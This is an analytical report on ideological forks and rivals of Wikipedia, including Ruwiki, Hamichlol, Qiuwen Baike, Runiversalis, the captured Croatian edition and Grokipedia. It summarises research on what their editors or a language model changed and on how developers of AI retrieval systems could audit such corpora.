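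Conservapedia's outlook is more obvious than that of any fork, but it is not a fork itself. Its contributors wrote their own articles, about 59,300 of them by October 2026. Schlafly, an American lawyer, founded it after other editors repeatedly reversed his edits to Wikipedia's article on the 2005 Kansas hearings about evolution. He argues that no encyclopedia can be neutral, so each should disclose its point of view. Baidu Baike, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, is not a fork either. Its users wrote its more than 30 million articles separately, under Chinese censorship rules.

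This definition excludes some sites with clear political constraints, such as Conservapedia. The distinction matters because most of a fork's pages remain about as good as the original's, so a developer who checks twenty articles at random may find nothing wrong. Conservapedia's bias is easier to notice, and the site covers too little to serve as a general reference corpus.

BaiduWiki comes closer to being a fork. It offers about a million articles in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese, which AI tools translated from Baidu Baike. But the same company controls both sites, so BaiduWiki is a foreign edition of Baidu Baike. It would also fail the concentration test unless Baidu rewrote contested articles for foreign readers. Selecting a million of 30 million articles could also introduce a slant, but showing this would require comparing the selected articles with the rest.

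The distinction between an edition and a fork may not matter much for an AI system. A system that searches English pages can now retrieve text that Baidu's contributors first wrote for a censored Chinese site. The tests classify an encyclopedia by its origin and edits, and do not predict its influence.

Hamichlol passes all three. Yosef Kaminer, a Hasidic rabbi in Israel, set up the institute behind it for Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews who avoid Wikipedia. By 31 May 2026 it had 376,120 articles. Its editors had written 3,203 of them from scratch, less than 1%, and the rest came from the Hebrew Wikipedia. Editors review the imported articles gradually, rewriting some and deleting those they consider wholly unsuitable. They mainly filter out material about homosexuality, material that conflicts with a creationist view, and material they consider immodest. They have also edited women out of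 photographs, including one of an Israeli cabinet.

Hamichlol filters its articles openly, for readers who want filtering. That is a good answer to anyone who accuses the site of deceiving those readers, and one might also object that it makes "ideological" an unfair label. But a person whose AI assistant retrieves a Hamichlol article without mentioning the filter has not consented to the filtering.

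Qiuwen Baike grew out of a group of Wikipedia editors in mainland China. The Wikimedia Foundation investigated the group and, in September 2021, banned seven people from all its sites. The new encyclopedia reportedly took about three-quarters of the Chinese Wikipedia's articles. It left out material on the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the internment camps in Xinjiang, and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Outsiders would struggle to measure how concentrated its changes are, because the random-article link draws only on a selection of good articles and ordinary readers cannot open the category pages.

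Runiversalis is a weaker case because there is less evidence. Anton Gorelkin, a member of the Russian parliament, announced that its creators had transferred the content of the Russian Wikipedia and were "cleaning the articles from propaganda". *Pro-Kremlin Wikipedia alternative off to a rough start* (2022), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, quotes this announcement and a manifesto that promises articles built on "traditional values". Runiversalis therefore meets the outlook test and, if Gorelkin was right, the copying test. The concentration test is unresolved, because DFRLab examined the home page and the main article on the war in Ukraine but did not compare the site's nearly 9,000 articles with their originals.

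It is also unclear who was behind Runiversalis. Its founders called themselves former Wikipedia editors and administrators, but *Russia's answer to Wikipedia* (Khatsenkova, 2022) calls the site state-supported and attributes its launch to the Russian authorities. Both accounts may be partly true. *Citation expected* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023) reports that some Wikipedia editors moved to Runiversalis for ideological reasons. Within days of its launch, the site closed its articles to unregistered visitors, which would also have kept out most search engines.

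Grokipedia is hard to place in the table because the copying test gives different results for different pages. Some of its articles are almost word-for-word copies of Wikipedia's, while a language model wrote others.

### Four ways a copy can differ

Once an encyclopedia passes the tests, one still has to find out what its editors changed. Suppose the original has this sentence about an invented town, with a citation to a human rights group: "On 3 May, police shot dead 12 people at a demonstration in Arden."

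| Difference | The copy | Would a fact-check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "On 3 May, police shot dead two people at a demonstration in Arden." | Yes |
| Changed terms | "On 3 May, police shot dead 12 people at a riot in Arden." | Only if the new term is clearly false |
| Omission | "On 3 May, a demonstration took place in Arden." | No |
| Changed source | The original sentence, now citing the interior ministry | No |

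A fact-check here means testing each statement in the copy against good evidence. This works well on claims like Conservapedia's statement that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer, because medical research has found no such link. It works less well when an editor attributes the claim to somebody. "The ministry says that two people died" is true if the ministry said so, even if the number is wrong.

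Changed terms are harder to judge, because a name often makes no claim that can be tested. DFRLab found that Runiversalis called the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", the Russian government's name for it. A checker can confirm that the government uses this name, but can't test whether it is the right one. Other terms do contain a testable claim. For example, "denazification", which Runiversalis gave as a reason for the invasion, presupposes that Nazis held power in Ukraine. Changed terms also affect which searches find the page.

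The Runiversalis article on the war had several omissions that a fact-check would miss. It listed Ukrainian military losses but no Russian ones, and described the economic damage to Ukraine but not to Russia. It gave United Nations estimates of civilian deaths without mentioning who was responsible.

Judging encyclopedia articles by their level of detail can also favor one that omits politically sensitive facts. Russia.Post's *How Russia is Creating its Own Alternative to Wikipedia* compares articles on Konstantin Novoselov, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize. The article on Znanie.Wiki, a site run by a society that the Russian president revived by decree, was more detailed than the one in the Russian Wikipedia, but it left out that Novoselov had signed an open letter in 2022 against the invasion of Ukraine.

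A fork can change an article's sources without changing its text. Most citations in the Runiversalis article on the war led to Kremlin-owned or pro-Kremlin outlets. A reader who follows such a link gets the rest of the story from that outlet. The change also affects later editors, because under a rule like due weight, the accepted sources determine how much space each view deserves. A user of an AI assistant would probably not notice the change, since the assistant cites the encyclopedia's page and not its footnotes.

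Readers can find omissions and changed sources only by comparing the copy with the original. They can do this with a fork, but not with Conservapedia or Znanie.Wiki, where a critic must first argue about what an article should contain. The comparison shows that the two texts differ, but not which one is slanted.

### Two encyclopedias without a false sentence

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the police in Arden were justified in shooting at demonstrators. Six facts, all true, bear on the question. The organisers had a permit, the police gave no warning, and most of the dead had wounds in the back. But some demonstrators carried guns, one of them shot an officer before the police fired, and others had set fire to the town hall.

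Both encyclopedias report the 12 deaths, but one also reports the permit, the lack of a warning and the wounds, while the other reports the guns, the injured officer and the fire.

Suppose the reader starts with even odds that the shooting was unjustified. Assume for simplicity that each fact about the permit, the warning or the wounds doubles those odds, and each fact about the guns, the officer or the fire halves them. The encyclopedia that criticises the police moves the odds to 8:1, a probability of 89%. The encyclopedia that defends the police moves them to 1:8, or 11%.

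A fact-checker would pass both articles. A reader who knew how each publisher chose its facts would trust the articles less, but nothing in either one shows that facts are missing. Someone who read both would have all six facts and be back at even odds.

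## State-compliant forks and state editing inside Wikipedia

Ruwiki started with 1.9 million articles, too many to compare with Wikipedia's by hand. In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) wrote a program to find what Ruwiki's editors had changed and ran it on almost every article that Ruwiki had copied. To their knowledge, this is the first study of how a fork altered Wikipedia's text to satisfy a country's laws.

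### Matching 1.9 million articles

Trokhymovych and colleagues took the article titles from a June 2023 copy of the Russian Wikipedia and looked up each one on both Wikipedia and Ruwiki. Explaining the differences between paired articles was harder than pairing them, because Wikipedia's editors kept working after Ruwiki made its copy. Two articles with the same title may differ because Ruwiki deleted a paragraph or because Wikipedia added one later.

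The program used revision numbers to tell these cases apart. Both sites run on MediaWiki software, which numbers every saved version of an article and records the number of the version before it. Ruwiki's copies kept these numbers. An article was an unchanged copy if its newest version on Ruwiki also appeared in Wikipedia's history. Otherwise, Ruwiki's editors had changed it, and the program compared their newest version with the last one both sites shared.

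Suppose an article's versions are numbered 101, 102, 103 and 104 on Wikipedia, and 101, 102, 103 and 900 on Ruwiki. The program compares version 900 with version 103, the last version they share. It ignores version 104, which Wikipedia's editors wrote after the split.

Of the 1,925,452 articles, 97.33% were unchanged copies. Another 0.92% were unavailable on Ruwiki because the site had deleted them or restricted access. Ruwiki's editors had changed the remaining 33,664, or 1.75%. They had altered the text of 0.96% of all articles and changed only other elements, such as formatting, images, tags or references, in another 0.79%. The figure for altered text would not include an article in which an editor only replaced an independent source with a ministry's press release and left the sentence as it was.

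The changed articles are much more popular than the rest, drawing about 14.2% of the Russian Wikipedia's page views. Articles with altered text account for 9.6 percentage points of that, and on average each gets about ten times as many views as a typical article (9.6 / 0.96). Wikipedia's editors had also undone edits to the changed articles almost twice as often as edits to the untouched ones, which suggests that the changed articles were already contested. Ruwiki's editors may not have picked articles for their popularity, since contested subjects attract readers anyway.

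### What Ruwiki's editors changed

Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia, compared with 1.75% of all articles.

Many of the changes are small. Wikipedia placed Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, in "Kherson region, Ukraine", while Ruwiki places it in the "Kherson region of Russia". Ruwiki's article on Vladimir Samokish, a Russian politician, still reports that the European Union and other governments have sanctioned him, but no longer gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Across the encyclopedia, Ruwiki's editors deleted mentions of Ukraine in 3,956 articles and added them in 1,068. In 1,598 articles, they added the name "Donetsk People's Republic", which Russia's proxies gave to the part of eastern Ukraine they seized in 2014. They most often added references to websites of the Russian government or the administrations of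 occupied territories, and most often deleted references to Ukrainian government websites.

To sort the changes by type, Trokhymovych and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarise the edits to each of 30,599 articles in at most 40 words. An embedding model turned the summaries into vectors, and a standard algorithm grouped nearby vectors. Eight groups scored best on a measure of how cleanly the groups separate. GPT-4o-mini then named each group after reading 20 of its summaries.

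In the first grouping, the model rated 78.1% of summaries as fitting their group, but only 1.6% of those in the group it had named "LGBT Rights and History". The researchers then had the model reassign the misfits, with "other" as an option, which raised the overall fit to 92%.

| Type of change | Share of changed articles | What the editors did |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 24.19% | Reassigned places in occupied regions from Ukraine to Russia or the "people's republics" |
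| General metadata | 18.24% | Updated templates and geographical labels, removed outdated references |
| Cultural metadata | 11.77% | Added locations, cultural labels and age ratings |
| Terms for the war | 11.24% | Removed words such as "invasion" and "war" |
| Editing notices | 10.37% | Removed a category that advises editors to take care |
| Sanctions | 8.23% | Removed or shortened references to the war as the reason |
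| Medicines | 5.32% | Tagged articles on drugs with Russian legislation |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.48% | Changed content on these subjects |
| Other | 10.16% | Various |

The changes concerning territory, terms for the war and sanctions add up to about 44%, or some 13,400 articles, which is 0.7% of the encyclopedia. Metadata, notices and medicine tags make up about 46%, and much of that would not affect an answer. One of the edits to the text updated the broadcast times of a television quiz show. It would therefore be wrong to describe all 33,664 changed articles as propaganda.

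The weak point of this classification is that the same model wrote the summaries, named the groups and judged the fit. The researchers rely on earlier work in which a model's judgements on a similar task closely matched those of human raters. But counts of countries, names and references, made with other tools, also show that the changes centre on the war.

*Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2026) compares Ruwiki's war-related edits in more than 13,000 articles with the original Wikipedia text. It uses Kullback-Leibler divergence to find the words most distinctive of each version. A word's contribution is its frequency in one text multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two texts. If "invasion" made up 8 of every 10,000 words on Wikipedia and 1 of every 10,000 on Ruwiki, it would contribute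 0.0008 × log₂(8), or 0.0024. A word equally common in both would contribute nothing. Wikipedia's distinctive words included direct terms for war and details of Ukrainian administration, while Ruwiki's included euphemisms for the war and new names for places. Because the corpus consists of war-related edits, the study shows how Ruwiki's editors reword such passages but not how often they do it.

Some edits go beyond changing names and remove information. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) found that Ruwiki had removed the section on the Ministry of Truth from its article on George Orwell's *1984*. The article on Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, had lost a sentence about his recruiting Russian prisoners to fight in Ukraine. One account, Beginner6767, made many of these edits.

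The censorship is also uneven. Meduza (2025) found that Ruwiki's article on opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation listed all 29 of the group's investigative films from 2015 to 2023, while the Russian Wikipedia mentioned six. An auditor who checked only that article might conclude that Ruwiki was more open than Wikipedia.

### Who did the editing

In August 2023, Ruwiki's editors made 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia, and they made very few at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues describe these as office hours and suggest that paid staff did much of the work. The period runs from 11:00 to 20:00 in Moscow, which is late for an office, so the quiet weekends fit this explanation better than the clock times do. Medeyko had also promised before the launch to pay editors.

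Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that the difference could also arise because the Russian Wikipedia has editors in many countries, whose combined activity would be spread more evenly over the day. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows who pays for Ruwiki. *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors* (Victoria, 2025), an opinion piece in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, cites reporting that links the funding to Yury Kovalchuk, a media owner close to Vladimir Putin, and puts the investment at about 2 billion roubles ($22 million). Medeyko says that the investors are private and that Ruwiki is independent of the government. "State-compliant" is a safer description than "state-run", because an encyclopedia that promises to obey Russian law can follow the state's line on the war without any official editing it.

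### What a random sample would miss

Suppose a developer considering Ruwiki as a reference corpus compares 100 randomly chosen articles with their originals. Each has a 99.04% chance of having unaltered text, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.9904¹⁰⁰, or 38%. The developer therefore has only a 62% chance of finding at least one article with altered text. With 20 articles, that chance falls to 18%. To raise it to 95%, the developer would have to compare 311.

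Users look up some subjects more than others. If their interests resemble those of the Russian Wikipedia's readers, 9.6% of their visits go to articles with altered text. Users therefore encounter altered text more often than the developer would expect, because the corpus as a whole looks almost unaltered.

An auditor can do much better by drawing articles in proportion to their page views. Thirty draws give a 95% chance of including at least one article with altered text. Choosing contested subjects works better still. If the auditor picks five articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia, the chance that Ruwiki's editors have changed at least one in some way is 1 − 0.225⁵, or 99.9%. But the auditor has to know which subjects to choose, and a list made for Ruwiki would be little use for Hamichlol, whose editors care about creation and modesty.

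These figures use page views from Wikipedia, but Ruwiki's readers may have different interests. RIA Novosti's *Названа самая популярная статья на Рувики в этом году* (2026) reports that Ruwiki's most popular article of the year was about Cleopatra, with nearly 1.5 million views. The topics people ask AI assistants about may differ from both. Altered sentences are also not always slanted, as the quiz show's broadcast times illustrate, so a sample large enough to include an altered article may still include no slanted one.

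Sampling articles from the fork also cannot reveal which ones are missing. In July 2023, for example, Ruwiki had no article on Russian forces' killing of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. To find such gaps, an auditor has to take titles from the original and check whether the fork has them. A retrieval system has no list of the original's titles, so when a user asks about a missing subject, it fetches the nearest remaining passage, which may be about the town rather than the killings.

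Repeating the full comparison avoids the problems of sampling, at least for copied articles. A small team of researchers did it in 2023 without special access, but it depends on both sites keeping their edit histories open. By April 2024, Ruwiki had removed the function that let readers compare any two versions of an article.

### Ruwiki since 2023

The study covers May to September 2023, when Ruwiki was still a test version, before its full launch in January 2024. It leaves out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote themselves, since these have no counterpart on Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues thought there would be few of them, because a new article takes more work than an edit. That assumption is now doubtful, because Ruwiki incorporated material from the Great Russian Encyclopedia in October 2024 and began using AI to write new articles and update old ones in 2025. The 1.75% figure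 is out of date, and nobody has published a current one.

Ruwiki's audience is hard to judge. Victoria called the site a failure in 2025, partly because Russians searched for "Wikipedia" 156 times as often as for "Ruwiki" on Yandex, the country's main search engine. Search counts are a poor measure of readership because people can reach an article without typing the encyclopedia's name. Kommersant's *«Вопрос достоверности данных становится критическим»* (2026), an interview with Medeyko, puts the audience at 13 million users. Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026) still says that Russia's attempts to replace Wikipedia have "largely fallen flat". For an AI system, the number of readers matters less than whether a developer or search engine includes the site. Yandex's model already had access to Ruwiki's text by June 2025.

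Ruwiki has become more closed. It opened registration to everyone in August 2023 and restricted editing to verified users from 1 January 2026. On 22 March it ended free editing and stopped publishing under its Creative Commons licence. The scope of the new terms is unclear, and in August Medeyko was still talking to Kommersant about working under an open licence. Ruwiki could set its own terms for articles its staff wrote from scratch, but text adapted from Wikipedia has to keep Wikipedia's terms.

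Wikipedia may also become harder to reach from Russia. On 19 November 2026, the Prosecutor General's Office warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it could declare the organisation "undesirable". Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026) explains that the authorities would then block the foundation's websites and could prosecute its volunteers. Donors could face up to five years in prison. Reading Wikipedia would remain legal, but sharing a link to it could be grounds for prosecution. A Russian company whose assistant shows its sources might then have a legal reason to retrieve from Ruwiki instead. Russian readers would also lose the easiest way to see what Ruwiki leaves out.

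### Influence without a fork

People can also try to change an encyclopedia's account of a war or a regime by editing Wikipedia itself. Kurek, Budak and Gilbert (2024), in *Wikipedia in Wartime*, interviewed experienced editors of English Wikipedia's articles on the war in Ukraine and found no evidence of a state-sponsored operation. The editors did describe disruptive edits from accounts that sided with Russia or with Ukraine. Interviews can only reveal operations that editors noticed, and the researchers themselves ask whether one might have succeeded despite the locks on contested pages.

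The clearest case of capture is the Croatian Wikipedia, which was controlled by a small group of nationalist administrators, rather than a government, from at least 2011 until 2020. Administrators are volunteers who can delete and lock pages and block other editors, and this group used those powers against people who disagreed with it. The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War, called it a labour camp and played down the killing there.

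Editors complained about the takeover, Croatian newspapers reported on it in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to use the site. But the complaints went to a community dominated by the people they were about. The group lost control only after volunteers from elsewhere in Wikimedia intervened and banned its most prominent administrator from all Wikimedia projects in late 2020. Others in the group lost their powers, and a report commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation confirmed the takeover in 2021.

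Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, asked why the Serbian Wikipedia largely escaped capture, although it is similar to the Croatian edition in size and age and faced similar threats. They interviewed members of both communities and concluded that the Croatian edition was an attractive target, had admitted few new people to positions of power early on, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. A comparison of two cases cannot show how much each factor mattered, but it suggests that an edition's rules for choosing administrators are worth checking before a developer relies on its articles.

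**Chinese Wikipedia.** Qiuwen Baike grew out of a group of mainland editors called Wikimedians of Mainland China. In September 2021, after investigating for about a year, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven people and removed the administrator powers of twelve more. That July, Hong Kong Free Press had reported that some members of the group discussed denouncing Hong Kong editors to the police under the national security law.

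The Foundation was mainly concerned about the safety of other editors and the group's influence over elections to trusted positions, some of which give access to personal data. It did not accuse the Chinese government of directing the group, and members of the group rejected the allegations. The Foundation withheld most of its evidence to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how much the group had changed any articles. The bans ended these people's work on Wikipedia, but the Foundation has no authority over Qiuwen Baike.

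The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In 2025, DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to the network's sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Chatbots have also repeated the network's claims, though this does not show that they got them from Wikipedia.

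A count of links does not show who added them or why. Some editors may have wanted to spread the network's material, while others may have found a convenient page through a search engine and not recognised the publisher. There was therefore no group to ban, and no single decision ended the practice. Editors can delete the links and blacklist the addresses, so that the software rejects any edit that adds them. But a network can keep registering new addresses that are not yet on the blacklist, and the smaller editions have few people to maintain one.

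### What an outsider can see

A fork and a captured edition hide different things.

| | Fork, such as Ruwiki | Captured edition, such as Croatian Wikipedia before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered version in the same language | Yes, as long as the original stays available | Only older versions, if someone wrote them before the capture |
| Edit histories | Public only if the publisher allows it | Public, apart from deleted pages |
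| Name and web address | The fork's own | Wikipedia's |
| Who can overrule the editors | The publisher | Volunteers elsewhere and the Wikimedia Foundation |

Unlike Ruwiki, the Croatian Wikipedia had no surviving original for comparison. Its page histories recorded every deleted sentence and its logs recorded most blocked editors, but the articles those editors would have written never existed. To notice what was missing, an outsider had to read Croatian and know the history well, or compare the articles with those in Serbian or Bosnian, which have slants of their own.

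People outside the captured Croatian edition of Wikipedia had the authority to remove its administrators, though they took about nine years to do so. Ruwiki is harder to correct because nobody outside it can make its editors restore a paragraph. However, a developer who distrusts Ruwiki can exclude it by blocking one web address. A filter that accepted everything from Wikipedia's address would have let the Croatian articles through for all nine years.

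## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia rewritten by a language model

A developer can exclude Grokipedia, like Ruwiki, by blocking one web address. It is harder to tell what the block would remove, because the site mixes copies of Wikipedia's articles with text by Grok, xAI's language model. Ruwiki's editors had changed about 34,000 copied articles after several months, while Grok appears to have rewritten several hundred thousand before Grokipedia opened.

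### Launch and growth

xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Polarizing knowledge?* quotes Musk's aim as "to purge out the propaganda". The next day, as Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact reports, Musk promised that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

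Michigan Public (2025) found 885,279 articles listed on Grokipedia's landing page on 28 October. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grokipedia 'Is Growing' After Surging to 1.8M Articles* gives 1,795,736 for 30 December. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports over 6 million by August 2026. The English Wikipedia has more than 7 million.

Musk said that xAI's programmers had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". The first version did favor popular articles. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) sorted Wikipedia's articles into four groups by page views. With references and editing activity held constant, an article had a 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia if it was in the least popular group and an 83% chance if it was in the most popular. Triedman and Mantzarlis calculated that Grokipedia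 launched with about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but that Wikipedia's articles on those subjects drew 69% of its page views that month.

Research has not kept up with this growth. The studies of Grokipedia's text and sources compare its articles with Wikipedia articles on the same subjects, so they do not cover articles that have no Wikipedia counterpart. Many also describe version 0.1, which xAI replaced in November 2025. The average length of the articles on politicians that Vlahos and colleagues examined fell from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2.

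### How much of it is copied

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the site, between 28 and 30 October 2025. They split each article and its Wikipedia counterpart into 250-token chunks, turned the chunks into vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between each chunk and its closest match in the other version. They could not trace changes through revision numbers, as researchers had done with Ruwiki, because Grokipedia does not run on Wikipedia's software.

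A footer on 56% of the articles attributes their content to Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. These articles had an average similarity of 0.90 to Wikipedia's, and the rest 0.77. The footer doesn't reliably show which articles were copied unchanged. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia power station in India had no footer, yet it repeated Wikipedia's text word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Articles with the footer come with a log of changes that Grok made to the original. Hadad and colleagues treated the footer as proof that an article was unchanged, so their results on rewriting are approximate.

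A similarity of 0.77 does not prove copying either, because two independent articles on one subject would also have similar vectors. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) provides a baseline by comparing Wikipedia with 1,000 encyclopedia articles that a language model wrote from parametric memory alone. Using a different embedding model, it reports a similarity to Wikipedia of 0.77 for these articles and 0.81 for Grokipedia's on the same subjects. The gap was much wider on a measure of shared vocabulary, at 0.26 and 0.49 respectively. Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, which may explain part of that gap, but their wording seems closer to Wikipedia's than a shared subject would require.

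Grok rewrote articles on contested subjects most heavily. Of the 2,056 Grokipedia articles that Triedman and Mantzarlis matched to Wikipedia's list of controversial topics, 93% lacked the footer, compared with 44% of all articles, and their average similarity was 0.73. Grok also rewrote Wikipedia's best articles more often than its weakest. Articles with Wikipedia's top quality grades mostly lacked the footer, while short, undeveloped ones usually had it. Hadad and colleagues likewise found that the number of references was the strongest predictor of rewriting, so the articles with the most careful sourcing were the most likely to get new text and new sources.

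Some rewritten articles take a different position from Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's article on masculism, a movement for men's rights, cites scholars who consider it anti-feminist or misogynist. Grokipedia's says that the movement's core claims "draw on verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone". Triedman and Mantzarlis warn against characterising the site from a handful of such examples.

Grokipedia's articles resemble Wikipedia's most in the introduction and less as they go on. Someone who reads only the opening paragraphs will underestimate how much the two differ. A retrieval system can fetch a passage from anywhere in an article, usually without the footer, so neither the model nor the user can tell whether Wikipedia's editors or Grok wrote it. A system that searches both sites may also retrieve the same copied passage twice and treat it as two sources that agree.

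### What it cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis graded the citations with both Wikipedia's source list and the outside experts' 0-to-1 scores.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" outlets | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" outlets | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to outlets that experts score at 0.6 or higher | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
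| The same, for articles without the footer | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Triedman's part-time work for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, is a reason to check the result. Anyone can do so because the two researchers published their data and code.

Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as the matching Wikipedia articles, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 citations on Wikipedia, about 13 went to generally reliable outlets and 3 to generally unreliable ones. Grokipedia had roughly 200 citations for each 100 on Wikipedia, with about 15 to reliable outlets and 11 to unreliable ones. Grok had therefore added a few reliable sources and many unreliable ones. The extra citations also help explain the ninefold rise in articles that cite a blacklisted source, since a longer list of references is more likely to include one.

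Out of tens of millions of citations, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront only 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. But an article can present such a source as ordinary evidence. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among the Clintons' associates, cites InfoWars twice without warning readers that the site is unreliable.

Grokipedia also cites text that Grok wrote. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations between X users and the Grok chatbot. One of these conversations, cited for a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. By September 2026, 29 of 1,000 heavily edited articles cited other Grokipedia pages, 269 times in all. A claim that Grok invented in a chat can therefore appear in an article with that chat as its only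 source.

The September figure comes from *Epistemic Substitution*, in which Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) studied what kinds of sources the two encyclopedias rely on. They took 1,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia's most-revised pages and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types, such as academic work, journalism and government documents. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's, while journalism made up 43.5% and 30.9%. Grokipedia's share of citations to think tanks and campaigning organisations was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share to user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's.

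This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited web domains and only two among Wikipedia's. The results differ partly because Triedman and Mantzarlis counted domains, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the books cited. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the newer study link to a book on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and many of these books are scholarly, which can't be seen from the domain. Mehdizadeh and colleagues' figures are the better guide for much-edited articles, and they found a lower academic share on Grokipedia in every broad subject area they tested. Neither study establishes whether this is also true of the millions of obscure articles.

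The eight types describe who published a source, not its quality, and a government report can be worse than a good blog. The boundaries between some types are also uncertain. Two models assigned the same type to 82% of a test sample. Where they differed, two human coders agreed only 30% of the time, so small differences between "news" and "opinion" mean little.

Grokipedia also cites sources at an unusually regular rate, about 21 citations per 1,000 words whatever the subject, while Wikipedia averages 34 and varies much more. Mehdizadeh and colleagues suggest this regularity would fit a mechanical quota, though xAI has not published the instructions that would confirm it. If they are right, some citations may have been added just to meet the quota.

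### Four measurements of political lean

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on six divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control. A classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored every sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Both encyclopedias scored mostly left of the midpoint, but Grokipedia scored further right than Wikipedia on all six issues, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Grokipedia also tended to place right-leaning sentences nearer the top of the page.

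Hadad and colleagues looked for praise and conflict in the introductions of 374 pairs of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The two encyclopedias mostly resembled each other. The exceptions included Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Steve Bannon, whose Grokipedia introductions contained more praise and less about controversy.

Vlahos and colleagues covered more countries and related their four models' verdicts to experts' ratings of each politician's party. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, by 0.22 points on the five-step scale for a typical difference between parties, and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. They were also more favourable to politicians from parties committed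 to democratic norms, which doesn't fit a simple far-right bias. The experts' party ratings explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's scores and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's.

The newest and largest comparison, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), covers the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Democrats' biographies differed by only 0.001 on average.

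Koch and Posztos then compared the lean with a standard score based on votes in Congress, which runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Across 1,022 politicians, Grokipedia's lean rose about twice as steeply with this score as Wikipedia's. The difference between the two encyclopedias is approximately 0.067 + 0.227 × score, where a positive result means that Grokipedia leans further right:

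- A liberal at −0.5 moves left by 0.047.
- A politician at 0 moves right by 0.067.
- A conservative at 0.5 moves right by 0.181.

They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. The formula supports the claim of stretching better than the claim of not favouring a party, because the conservative in this example moves almost four times as far as the equally distant liberal, and only politicians with scores below about −0.3 move left.

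| Study | Pairs of articles | Who or what judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eibl and colleagues | 6 on US controversies | Classifier trained on newspapers | Both mostly left of the midpoint, Grokipedia further right |
| Hadad and colleagues | 374 introductions | One language model | Mostly alike, more praise for some figures on the right |
| Vlahos and colleagues | 1,394 on politicians worldwide | Four language models | Grokipedia less neutral, kinder to the economic right |
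| Koch and Posztos | 1,614 on US politicians | Sentence classifier and a phrase count | Republicans' articles further right, Democrats' unchanged on average |

All four studies place Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia or find it more favorable to people on the right, but they disagree about how it treats the left. Vlahos and colleagues found that it portrays socially liberal politicians less favorably, and Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that its articles on Keir Starmer and the congresswoman Pramila Jayapal dwell on controversies. Koch and Posztos found that its biographies of the most liberal politicians read as if a more liberal author had written them. These findings may all be correct, because an article can use a politician's vocabulary and also list more accusations. Nobody has tested for both in the same set of articles.

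### How far to trust a model as judge

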